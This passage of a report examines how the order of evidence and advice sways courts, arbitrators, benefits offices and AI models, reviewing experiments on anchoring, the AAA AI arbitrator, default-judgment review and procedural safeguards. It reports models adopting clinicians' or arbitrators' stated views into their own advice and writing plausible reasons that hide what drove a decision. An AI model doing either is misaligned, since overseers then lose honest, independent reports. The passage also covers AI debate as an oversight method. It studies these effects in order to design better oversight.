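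Insurers tend to keep such histories in date order, which puts the newest entry next to the question. When timestamps showed that one source was more recent, the models that Carletti and colleagues tested usually relied on it, especially if it also came last. That helps when the newest entry is the best evidence. But if the claim depends on an old entry, such as a note of damage from before the policy began, its date and position both make the model less likely to rely on it.

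A warning that a source was unreliable had less influence than a date. The worst results came when the models also saw a forecast from an outside tool that contradicted the correct evidence. When the forecast came last, Qwen3 and Gemma models often got nearly every answer wrong, even though the evidence they needed was in the prompt. Accuracy improved substantially when the evidence came after the forecast. These were small models that answered without reasoning, and the experimenters had made every forecast wrong. Still, an insurer that prints an automated fraud score at the end of a claim history is using the layout that produced the most errors in this experiment.

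### People without lawyers

In US federal courts, 27% of civil cases from 2000 to 2019 had at least one party without a lawyer, and in state courts the share is about three-quarters. Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that people without lawyers would get worse results from AI than tests of legal reasoning suggest. For the tests, experts have already removed irrelevant details from the questions and put the facts in a helpful order. People without lawyers often bury the key fact in the middle of a long story. In a 2011 survey, chief judges and court clerks listed this as a recurring problem, along with missing facts and narratives in an unhelpful chronological order.

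Lou and Shin combine this with the 2023 finding that models use the middle of a text less well. The first half of their argument has good support. In a separate experiment they cite, lay people and lawyers wrote claims from the same facts, and retired judges who did not know which were which rated the lay versions lower overall. The second half is weaker now that the position of information in a text lowers large models' scores on retrieval tests by only a few points.

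In their own small experiment, they surrounded 100 law exam questions with sentences about beautiful scenery, or scattered such sentences through the questions. The accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell. But they did not compare results for text in the middle with results for text at the beginning or end, so the extra text alone could have caused the drop. They present the experiment as a starting point for discussion and draw no firm conclusion.

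People without lawyers may be at risk less because of where a fact appears in the file than because nothing points to it. A lawyer for the homeowner would write on the first page that the damp began before the storm and cite page 140. That sentence would direct the model to the fact, as the question does in a retrieval test. A homeowner without a lawyer might mention the damp halfway through an account of a difficult winter and never connect it with the storm. The model would then have to identify the fact and its importance without help, and the retrieval tests do not measure how often it would do so.

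An experiment could separate the two disadvantages using real statements from people without lawyers. One version would move the key paragraph to the front without changing its words, and another would leave the paragraph in place but add a sentence at the front explaining why that paragraph matters. If the second version helped more, a court form with the question "What is the most important fact in your case, and where is the proof?" might help these litigants more than a model with better recall.

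## Experiments with people who work alongside a model

In most of the deployments described at the start, a model supplies an opinion, an analysis or a draft, and a person decides. If that output anchors people's judgment, those who see it before forming a view should agree with it more often than those who see it afterwards, including when it is wrong. Several experiments have compared the two orders, mostly on medical tasks, where researchers can check the answers.

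### X-rays with the AI's answer shown first or second

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI tool gave every finding a confidence score and flagged it as present if the score was at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags with the image. The other eight had to record provisional answers before seeing the scores and flags, and could then change their answers.

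| | AI's answer shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Marked a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Correct when the AI was right, clearest findings | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, clearest findings | 62% | 66% |

The differences look small partly because most findings are absent from most X-rays, so agreement is high anyway. The flags had a more visible effect near the 60% threshold. Radiologists who saw the AI's answer at once marked 20% of findings scored just below the threshold and 48% of those just above, a jump of 28 percentage points. The jump was 15 points for those who gave their own answer first. The extra influence was mostly on findings not critical to the animal's health.

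The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. Their final answers were therefore almost the same as if they had worked alone. Recording a view first protected them from the tool's mistakes, but they also lost most of its help, and the tool was more accurate (94%) than they were. Answering first took no extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

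On the clearest findings, seeing the AI's answer at once gained 2 points when the AI was right and lost 4 when it was wrong. If those figures were exact, answering before seeing it would be better only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. But the 4-point loss has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the true threshold could be very different.

### Judging guilt with a misleading AI

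In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with a legal task. They asked 150 lay people in Spain to rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low in three criminal cases. Within each case, the witness statements all supported the same conclusion. A fictitious AI system's output matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

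One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment with the rating off the screen. The other group judged first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it. In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66% of the people who judged before seeing it were correct, compared with 37% of those who judged after.

This advantage largely disappeared by the end. Once the people who had judged first saw the wrong rating, only 43% still gave the correct answer, and chance could easily explain the remaining gap between 43% and 37%. Of the 74 people in this group, only 10 ended with the AI's rating, while 32 ended with "medium", so the wrong advice mostly made people unsure. In a criminal trial, where a juror in doubt should acquit, this uncertainty would matter most when the evidence pointed to guilt.

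A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave much the same result. When the AI was wrong, people who had already seen its rating placed guilt 9 to 10 points closer to that rating, on a 100-point scale, than people who had not. With the rating on the screen, about 30% of each group answered all three misleading cases correctly.

Writing down a view first therefore made the radiologists reluctant to change it, but had little effect on these lay people's final answers. Expertise may explain the difference, and so may the form of the task. Agudo and colleagues asked people to confirm or modify the AI's rating, which made that rating the starting point even for those who had already judged the case. The radiologists had their own answers in front of them and had to decide whether to change them.

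Advice can also discourage people from admitting doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people with no money at stake said they did not know in 35% of cases without AI advice and 1% with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. An adjudicator sometimes needs to conclude that a party has not proved its case, or to ask for another document, and an early recommendation might make either less likely.

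### When the model sees the person's view

A person who goes first can also influence the model. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to use a customised GPT-4 either from the start of a case or after writing their own answers. Physicians who used the model from the start scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%, up from 75% before they consulted it. The 3-point difference could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, physicians who started with the model scored 8.9% higher (p = 0.026).

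The model alone scored at least 87%, so relying on it was usually a good idea. But the order also changed the model's advice. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the model's context. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it often failed to. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the model's output included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the physician went first, compared with 3% where the model went first. The physicians who went first may have done worse on the final diagnosis because the model's second opinion partly repeated their own.

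Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this echo in 21 configurations of eight models. Each model diagnosed 61 published cases alone and again after seeing a clinician's list of possible diagnoses. A list that left out the correct diagnosis made the models 5.4 percentage points less likely, on average, to include it. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. A list that contained the correct diagnosis made them 20.4 points more likely to include it, though some of that gain was copying. Signalling that the clinician was uncertain recovered the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way.

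A judge who records a provisional view should therefore keep it out of the model's context, because otherwise the model's agreement is weak evidence that the view is right.

### Keeping the two opinions separate

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI system decide a case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has seen neither answer, breaks the tie. Using over 41,000 human decisions from 10 existing datasets, including medical images and predictions of rearrest, Berger and colleagues calculated that this procedure would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises one person.

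The gain came from cases in which the AI was right and the first person wrong. Advised people switched to the AI's correct answer 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, advised people did better. They kept the correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time.

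Overall, separate opinions gained 10.4 points in cases the AI got right and lost 11.9 in those it got wrong. On these figures, the procedure is worthwhile if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. In these datasets it was right 77% of the time.

The 47% figure also shows that the opinions were less independent than they looked. If each person is right with probability $p$, the AI is right with probability $a$, and their errors are unrelated, the procedure's accuracy is

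$$pa + p^2(1-a) + (1-p)\,a\,p.$$

The three terms are the probabilities of agreement on the correct answer, a tie broken correctly against the AI, and a tie broken correctly in its favour. With $p = 0.7$ and $a = 0.8$, they add up to 83%, compared with 80% for the AI alone. The real figure is lower because people and the AI tend to make errors on the same hard cases.

The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of its advantage may come from that extra person, since people who received AI advice always decided alone. The procedure also did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons on fake hotel reviews, which people could barely tell from real ones.

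### Judges who receive risk scores

Most of the evidence on working judges concerns tools that score how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) concluded from a review of this research that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions. In the first randomised field trial, judges followed the tool's recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it.

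The 70% includes decisions that judges would have made anyway. The same caution applies to RisCanvi, which Catalan prison officials use to assess the risk of reoffending. Officials see its rating first and then confirm or modify it. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials disagreed with the rating only 3.2% of the time.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges relied too much on the scores, and in one study the scores' influence declined over time. Most of these tools are simple statistical formulas that produce a score or a risk category. A language model can supply reasons, citations and a finished decision, and the research on scores doesn't show whether these might persuade a judge more or make errors easier to spot.

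### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's system puts much of the model's work before the human decision. It launched in November 2025 for construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Both parties have to agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* sets out the sequence:

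1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The model summarises them, and the parties check and correct the summaries.
2. The model produces a timeline and summaries of the case and its key issues. The parties can comment on these for the arbitrator.
3. The model prepares summaries of the key issues for the human arbitrator to edit. It then analyses those issues, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
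4. The model drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and issues.

The parties never see the analyses of the key issues or the draft award.

If the roof dispute went through this process, the arbitrator could be anchored at several points. The model's list of issues might present the case as a question about the storm, when the homeowner thinks it is about loose flashing. The arbitrator would then read an analysis of each issue and, later, a draft with a proposed sum. The sentencing experiments found that judges' own figures move towards numbers they have seen. None of the published steps requires the arbitrator to record a view of the outcome before reading the analysis.

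The arbitrator can also influence the model. If the arbitrator comments that the storm evidence looks weak, the model may build that opinion into the draft, much as other models adopted clinicians' diagnoses. The draft would then seem to confirm the arbitrator's view, even though it was partly based on that view.

The parties can catch a wrong date or a missing argument, but they do not see the analysis, so they cannot check whether it gives the storm too much weight. That is the job of the arbitrator, who is "ultimately responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiencies", according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*.

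The arbitrator's signature shows that they accepted the award, but not that they would have reached it without the draft. If arbitrators left nine drafts in ten unchanged, the drafts might be excellent or the anchoring might be strong. Frequent changes would not prove careful review either. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode AI advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. To test for anchoring, the association could have arbitrators in randomly chosen cases decide on an outcome before seeing the model's analysis, then compare their awards with those in other cases.

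### Default judgments in Los Angeles

When a defendant does not respond to a claim, the claimant can ask for a default judgment. The court still has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements, such as the time limit for suing. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case.

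Worledge and colleagues built a GPT-4.1 assistant that recommends an answer on each of seven requirements and links it to quotations or tables in the file. They had 66 law students review 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement (about 94%, compared with 88%) and took 25.9% less time. The assistant alone was about 93% accurate.

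Worledge and colleagues measured over-reliance by counting cases in which a student followed a wrong recommendation on a requirement that a student without the assistant had judged correctly. They found only a few such cases per requirement, and students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The sample of errors is fairly small, since the assistant's accuracy implies roughly 100 wrong recommendations in 1,428 checks.

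The assistant's effect on finding real defects varied by type of defect. Students with the assistant spotted 94% of the inconsistencies between the original claim and the judgment requested, compared with 61% for students without it. They spotted slightly fewer of the defects in the debtor's address, 63% compared with 68%, but that is a difference of one case in 19.

The recommendations were on the page from the start, so the trial cannot show whether students would have caught more errors by checking the file first. Citations make a wrong recommendation easier to check when the quoted passage does not support it. They help less when the model has missed a page, because they lead the reviewer to the evidence the model found. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court. It could include a group that answers before seeing the recommendations.

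### People who judge debates between models

In an AI debate, two models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Researchers have proposed this as a way for people to supervise models on questions they could not easily answer alone. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this method with 369 people, who each read one debate about a detective story. One model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The models took turns describing the scene, arguing and replying.

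The main experiment added rhetorical techniques, such as jargon or extra length, to one side's speeches. These techniques moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. One of them placed information to try to create an anchor. Its estimated effect was 9.2 points, but the margin of error included zero.

Speaking order seemed to matter more. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the model making the correct accusation spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. That would be a primacy effect, even though the second speaker also had the last word.

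However, the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The correct side spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The 63% and 41% therefore come from different mysteries, and the two in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier to solve.

Liu and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the difference, but their calculation counts the 369 readers as separate evidence about order. Everyone who read a given story saw the same side speak first, so the sample is closer to four. The correct side spoke first in two of the four stories, and there are only six possible pairs. If order had no effect and the pair was chosen at random, the largest gap those stories could produce would still occur one time in six. Showing half the readers of each story the opposite order would separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the story.

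## Rules of legal procedure that guard against order effects

A court normally hears a case once, in one order, and cannot find out what it would have decided if the order had been different. Legal procedure therefore deals with order indirectly, by setting who speaks last, controlling what the decision-maker sees early, or bringing in another decision-maker. Most of these rules are older than the experiments on order effects, and lawmakers usually justified them on other grounds, such as fairness to the accused.

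### The right to be heard and to reply

Lawyers often sum up this right in the Latin maxim *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side". Suttle and Lillis point out that a hearing is fair only if the decision-maker is still open to persuasion when the other side begins. They also cite a standard account of the right, under which a decision must rest only on material that the parties could see and answer.

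People seem to stay open to the other side. In the safe-theft experiments, participants who leaned towards guilt halfway through often acquitted after seeing the defence's evidence. German criminal courts normally ask the defendant for comments after each item of evidence. If the belief-adjustment model is right, this should reduce the last speaker's advantage.

The time between the two sides' cases may matter as well. In *It Must Have Been Him*, Carbone (2015) studied how mock jurors reinterpret evidence to fit the verdict they are moving towards. Among those who acquitted, the reinterpretation was weaker when the defence's case immediately followed the prosecution's than when there was a delay, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

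Applying this right takes more than giving a model both parties' pages, because the context may also contain past cases, automated scores and instructions that neither party has seen. In the refund experiments by Yao and colleagues, the decisions recorded in past cases had a large effect on new ones. A customer who never saw those cases could not have explained why they differed from their own. An operator should therefore send the parties everything in the context that bears on their case. The American Arbitration Association lets parties correct its model's summaries but does not show them the model's analysis.

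German law requires a court to warn the defendant before it convicts them under a different provision from the one in the charges or departs from a provisional assessment it gave during the hearing. A similar rule for points that emerge late would help if a model's draft in the roof dispute relied on a time limit that neither party had mentioned. The parties could then respond before the draft became a decision.

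### Who speaks last

In US federal criminal trials, the prosecution makes the first closing argument, the defence answers, and the prosecution then replies. *Rule 29.1. Closing Argument* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2015) includes drafters' notes explaining that defendants should know the prosecution's actual arguments before deciding whether and how to answer them. This is a good reason for the prosecution to speak first, but it doesn't explain why the prosecution also speaks last.

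The usual explanation for letting the prosecution speak last is that it has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and should get a last chance to do so. The law professor John Mitchell criticised this in a 2000 article, arguing that American criminal procedure otherwise gives its formal advantages to defendants because its main purpose is to protect innocent people. In *Suggest Change to Fed. R. Civ. P. 29.1*, Kerzetski (2020) sent the article to the federal rules committee and asked it to abolish the prosecution's reply. Minnesota once gave the defence the last speech in every criminal trial, but later changed its law.

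Mitchell also reports a counterargument in favour of the prosecution speaking last. A convicted defendant can appeal if the prosecutor says something improper in the last speech, but the prosecution has no remedy if the defence does so and wins an acquittal.

The Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules decided not to pursue the proposal, according to its *Minutes* (2021). One participant defended the current order by pointing to the burden of proof. Another noted that more than half of the federal appeal circuits bar the prosecution from raising new topics in its reply, so the defence should have nothing new to answer.

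Prosecutors can still gain an advantage by saving most of their arguments for the reply. Some judges then let the defence speak again, according to NYU School of Law, and some jurisdictions allow the prosecution a reply only if the defence has presented evidence. In *United States v. Smith* (2020, Justia), the trial judge let prosecutors skip their first speech and keep the reply. The appeal court held that this violated Rule 29.1 but upheld the conviction.

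In Germany, the prosecution may also reply to the defence, but the defendant has the last word. The court must offer it even if the defendant's lawyer has already spoken. The BGH (2009), Germany's highest criminal court, quashed the homicide conviction of a man sentenced to ten years because the trial court had not let him speak again after the prosecutor responded to his last word by asking to keep him in custody. The BGH could not rule out that this had affected the verdict. The accused also has the right to the last word in Switzerland (Stoll, 2018).

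Most of the experiments found a recency effect, which suggests that speaking last gives some advantage. But they usually changed the order of whole blocks of evidence, which may have more influence than a speech about evidence the court has already heard. Imhoff and Nickolaus changed only the order of the two sentencing demands and detected no effect on the law students they tested. If the recency effect extends to closing speeches, the German rule makes wrongful convictions less likely and wrongful acquittals more likely, while the American rule does the opposite.

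A criminal court can justify favouring the accused, because convicting an innocent person is usually seen as the worse error. In the roof dispute, a wrong decision costs either party the same £8,000, so neither has a special claim to speak last.

Copying the German rule into a prompt could hurt the defendant. On the split appeals, Claude Sonnet 4.5's reversals mostly favoured the party listed second, but DeepSeek 3.1's mostly favoured the party listed first. Always putting the defendant's page last would therefore probably help defendants with Claude and harm them with DeepSeek. The ban on new points in a final reply is easier to adapt. If the last submission contains new evidence, the software can reopen the file to the other party before the model decides.

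### Instructions before the evidence, discussion after it

US judges usually tell jurors at the start of a trial to keep an open mind and not to discuss the case until they have heard everything. Some also explain the presumption of innocence and the burden of proof before the evidence, instead of only at the end. Weld and Roff's experiment shows why this is needed, since most people in it thought the defendant was guilty after hearing only the charge.

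In a 1979 mock trial by the psychologists Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman, jurors convicted less often if they heard about these principles before the evidence. A general warning seems to do less, since it did not remove the recency effect among Costabile and Klein's mock jurors. Banning early discussion could plausibly help, but there is little direct evidence for it beyond the one mock trial described by JD Supra.

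An operator using a model can put the legal test before the evidence and repeat the question at the end. This also guards against the failures some models show when the task is in the middle of the prompt. Telling the model to ignore order is not enough, as the results for typed decision models showed.

The equivalent of the ban on early discussion is not asking the model for a view until both sides' material is in the context. An early answer stays in the conversation and can make the model either more or less likely to change its answer, as it did on the split appeals. It may also influence the user, and starting a new conversation does not undo that.

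### Keeping material out or holding it back

US federal judges can exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. In Germany, a criminal court hears about a defendant's previous convictions only if they matter to the decision, and the presiding judge chooses when. In Chapman and Bornstein's study, the size of a claim influenced the finding on liability. Civil courts can prevent this by deciding whether a defendant is liable before they hear evidence about the amount of damages.

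Excluding material works best if the decision-maker never sees it. Bystranowski and colleagues cite experiments in which figures from inadmissible evidence, and even from a meritless objection, acted as anchors. This is a problem for judges who sit without a jury, because they usually have to read a document to decide whether to exclude it.

Material is easier to keep from a model than from a person. A clerk or a separate model can rule on a disputed page, and the model that decides the case can receive a file without it. Removing a page is more reliable than adding a warning, because warnings did not always help in the experiments on earlier scores. The parties still need to see what the clerk or model removed and have a chance to object.

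Some material belongs in the file but not at the start. For example, a benefits office may need to know about an earlier refusal, but not while assessing how far the claimant can walk.

### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic scientists have developed a more precise method for withholding material, called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner who looks at a suspect's fingerprint first may start to see its features in a blurred mark from the crime scene. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes a procedure in which examiners study the crime scene mark and record its distinctive features before they see the suspect's print. After that, they can make only limited changes to their analysis and must document each one.

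The method became more prominent after 2004, when the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) quotes an account that attributes the FBI laboratory's later focus on a linear approach partly to an official finding of circular reasoning in that case.

An expanded version covers all the information an expert might receive. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024), examiners start with the actual evidence and then move to other material, beginning with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. Dror applies this to police work, where a detective should watch camera footage before reading eyewitness statements.

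There is good evidence that outside information can influence examiners. In an early experiment cited in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments of the same prints when they believed the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The 2025 study found that randomly assigned similarity scores influenced people who judged possible matches from a face search. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

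These studies establish the problem but do not test whether sequential unmasking solves it. The experiment with veterinary radiologists comes closer to testing this. Recording an answer first weakened the AI's influence on the radiologists, but they also lost most of the AI's help.

To decide what an examiner should not see, *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (2023) uses a test from the US National Commission on Forensic Science. Let $E$ be what the examiner observes, $H$ the hypothesis that both prints come from the same person, $A$ the hypothesis that they come from different people, and $C$ a piece of background information. The information is irrelevant to the examiner's task if

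$$P(E \mid H) = P(E \mid H, C) \quad \text{and} \quad P(E \mid A) = P(E \mid A, C).$$

The curve of the surface a print came from is relevant because it changes how the print would look. A confession does not change how the print would look, so it is irrelevant to examining the print, although it may be strong evidence for the court.

A court can count a confession twice if the fingerprint examiner hears about it before reporting a match. Suppose the confession has a likelihood ratio of 10 and the fingerprint has one of 20, and the two are independent. By Bayes' rule, together they multiply the odds of guilt by 200. If hearing about the confession leads the examiner to report a stronger match, with a ratio of 100, the court multiplies the odds by 1,000 instead, because the confession has also increased the weight of the fingerprint.

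*Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) cites a mathematical analysis in which Bill Thompson found that if irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. The paper uses this analysis to respond to people who argue that context makes examiners more accurate.

An adjudicator cannot follow the test in the same way, because their job is to combine the confession with the fingerprint. But the test is useful for narrower tasks given to a model. For example, a model can check whether two signatures match without being told that the claimant has been accused of fraud. A judge who uses a model's recommendation can do the equivalent by reading the file and recording provisional findings before opening the recommendation, then giving a reason for every change to those findings.

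### One question at a time

German judges vote on a case question by question. Under the Courts Constitution Act, a judge who loses one vote must still take part in the next, so a judge who was outvoted on acquittal still votes on the sentence. In US civil trials, a judge can ask the jury for a special verdict, which gives a separate written answer on each disputed fact.

Separate findings are meant to stop a view on one issue from settling the others, and Carbone's mock jurors show how easily that happens. They rated eight pieces of evidence, including an eyewitness, a polygraph test and an alibi. Their ratings of similar evidence outside the context of the trial were only loosely related, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how closely ratings are related) of 0.47. By the end of the trial, alpha had risen to 0.81.

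People also interpreted the same phone records and alibi differently depending on which verdict they already favoured. On a scale from −7 (innocent) to +7 (guilty), those leaning towards guilt rated this evidence +2.2 on average, while those leaning towards innocence rated it −0.8. Asking the questions separately may not prevent this in a person, who remembers the earlier answers, but a model can answer each question in a fresh context.

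Suppose a disability benefit is open to anyone who has lived in the country for two years, has a condition likely to last another year, and cannot reliably walk 50 metres. The claimant's file begins with a letter refusing an earlier claim and ends with an assessor's report. If a model decides the whole claim at once, it may give the letter and the report extra weight because they come first and last. The benefits office instead asks the model about each of the three requirements separately, in a new context that contains only the relevant pages.

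| Question | Pages supplied | Model's answer, with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Two years' residence? | Tenancy agreement, tax records | Yes. The tenancy began four years ago (page 8). |
| Likely to last another year? | Letters from two doctors | Yes. The specialist describes the arthritis as permanent (page 23). |
| Unable to walk 50 metres reliably? | Claimant's diary, physiotherapist's notes, assessor's report | Unclear. The claimant usually stops after 30 metres (page 31), but walked to the assessment room (page 58). |

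The caseworker checks each quotation against the file. On the third question, the caseworker also reads all the pages and writes down a view before opening the model's answer. The office combines the three answers only after that. The caseworker then reads the earlier refusal, in case it contains a fact that needs an explanation.

In this example, the separate answers show that the claim depends on a single question. They also show that the file lacks a useful fact, the distance to the assessment room, which the office can measure. The assistant that helped law students check default judgments in Los Angeles had a similar layout.

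Splitting a claim does not remove order effects within each question, because the assessor's report still has to come before or after the claimant's diary. If all three questions were close and a different order would change each answer 10% of the time, independently, at least one answer would change in 27% of claims. But the office would know which answer to examine.

Splitting can also change the result for reasons unrelated to order. If each of the three conditions is 70% likely to be met, and they are independent, the chance of meeting all three is about 34%. An adjudicator who asks whether each condition is probably met would approve the claim, while one who asks whether the claimant probably qualifies overall would refuse it. The office needs to settle which question the law requires before it designs the prompts.

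### Written reasons

When a German court convicts someone, its written judgment must state the facts it found proved. A duty to give reasons helps the losing party understand the decision and helps an appeal court check it. People also hope that decision-makers will weigh the evidence more carefully if they know they must explain themselves.

Carbone tested this with 306 mock jurors, who read three pieces of evidence for each side in random order, followed by two ambiguous ones. One group knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict to the lawyers in writing and to the researcher in person. Another group played devil's advocate by listing the flaws in each piece of evidence from the opposing lawyer's point of view. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

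None of these tasks detectably reduced how far people's ratings of the evidence shifted towards their verdict. The devil's advocates were clearly doing the task, since they raised about seven problems each, but their ratings shifted about as much whether they raised many problems or few. The analysis left out 46 people who changed sides between their midway view and their verdict.

Order affected verdicts in the control group, where 73% acquitted when the defence's evidence came second, compared with 48% when it came first. It made no significant difference in any of the other three groups. But Carbone tested each group separately, which doesn't establish that the groups differed from one another. A rough calculation from the published percentages, assuming groups of equal size, puts the average effect in the other three groups at 2 or 3 percentage points. A difference this large from the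 control group would then arise by chance about 8% of the time. The tasks may have helped, but the experiment would need to be repeated with more people to confirm it.

A model's written reasons may not reveal what caused its decision. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's models gave plausible analyses for contradictory answers, and the model in Naphade's experiment usually failed to name the document that mattered most to its answer. If a model finds for whichever party comes first, it can write a sensible judgment for either of them without mentioning the order. The reasons are still useful for checking facts and citations, but to find out what influenced the decision, someone has to change the input and see whether the answer changes.

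### Several deciders, with the junior voting first

The Courts Constitution Act also sets the order in which judges vote. Lay judges vote before professional ones, less senior judges vote before more senior ones, and the presiding judge votes last. This makes it harder for junior members to follow the most senior vote, although they may already know the others' views from the discussion. However, if the court has appointed a rapporteur, a judge who prepares the case for the others, that judge votes first and may influence everyone else.

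Evidence from forensic science supports keeping opinions separate. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) describes the only study of how a second examiner checks a firearms comparison. The odds of disagreement were five times as high when the second examiner did not know the first examiner's conclusion. For example, if second examiners disagreed in 10% of the checks made without that knowledge, they would disagree in about 2% of the checks made with it. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had a higher professional status, which supports letting the junior person go first.

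An operator can get separate opinions by running several models in separate contexts and collecting all their answers before anyone compares them. If three models each have a 10% chance of error and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. Three copies of the same model would do much worse. If they read the pages in the same order, they share the same position bias, and voting mainly removes random variation between runs. Different models help more, but the typed decision models in the study by Lukassen and colleagues still tended to reverse their verdicts on some of the same pairs.

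A model that drafts an award for a human arbitrator has the same role as the rapporteur. To apply the junior-first principle to the arbitrator, the system would have to hide the draft until the arbitrator had recorded a view.

A panel also has to choose between voting on each question and voting on the outcome. In the benefits claim, suppose Ana thinks the claimant meets both the residence and walking conditions, Ben accepts only residence, and Chloe accepts only walking. Each condition gets two of the three votes, so the claim succeeds if the panel votes on each question. If they vote on the outcome, the claim fails because Ben and Chloe both vote to refuse it. An operator who combines the answers of several models faces the same choice and should make it before seeing the answers.

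### Appeal

An appeal puts the case before new judges, but they rarely start afresh. They know who won, and their review is often limited to whether the lower court followed the rules, so they do not decide the facts again. If a court heard the evidence in a permitted order, the losing party usually cannot appeal just because another order might have produced a different verdict.

The consequences vary when a court breaks a rule about the order of speaking. The American court in *Smith* upheld the conviction, while the BGH ordered a new trial because it could not exclude an effect on the verdict. Carbone gives a reason for caution about the American doctrine of harmless error, which lets a conviction stand if a mistake probably made no difference. Courts applying it tend to assume that flawed evidence can be set aside without affecting the rest. If the flawed evidence changed how jurors interpreted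 the other evidence, setting it aside later does not undo that influence.

The experiments on models suggest that a reviewer should not start by reading the first decision. GPT-4.1 corrected half as many of an older model's errors when it could see the older model's wrong label. On appeal, a person or a different model could therefore decide the claim from the file and only then read the first ruling. The reviewer can still explain why the two decisions differ.

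A party who wants to challenge a model's decision also needs a record of what the model received. In Germany, the official record of the hearing is normally the only proof that the court observed the required formalities, including the defendant's last word. A complete log of the model's context and settings would serve the same purpose for an AI tribunal. It would also let the appeal body check whether swapping the parties' pages changed the winner and, if it did, send the case to a person.

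### The EU duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output.

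High-risk uses include helping a court research facts and law or apply the law to a case. They also include public authorities' use of AI to assess eligibility for benefits, so the duty would generally cover the disability example in an EU country. The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

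Being aware of a bias may not be enough to avoid it. Most of the junior lawyers in the dice experiment called the number irrelevant, yet it still influenced the sentences they chose. Article 14 does not generally require a person to form a view before seeing the system's output. A court could teach its judges about automation bias, give them the power to reject any recommendation, and still show them the recommendation before they read the file.

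Two provisions of the Act come closer to regulating order. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face, at least two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act also exempts some systems from the high-risk category if they only improve or check work that a person has already completed and do not profile people. This gives developers a reason to build tools that come after the human assessment, but it doesn't require a court using a high-risk system to make its own assessment first.

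## Hearing the same case again in another order

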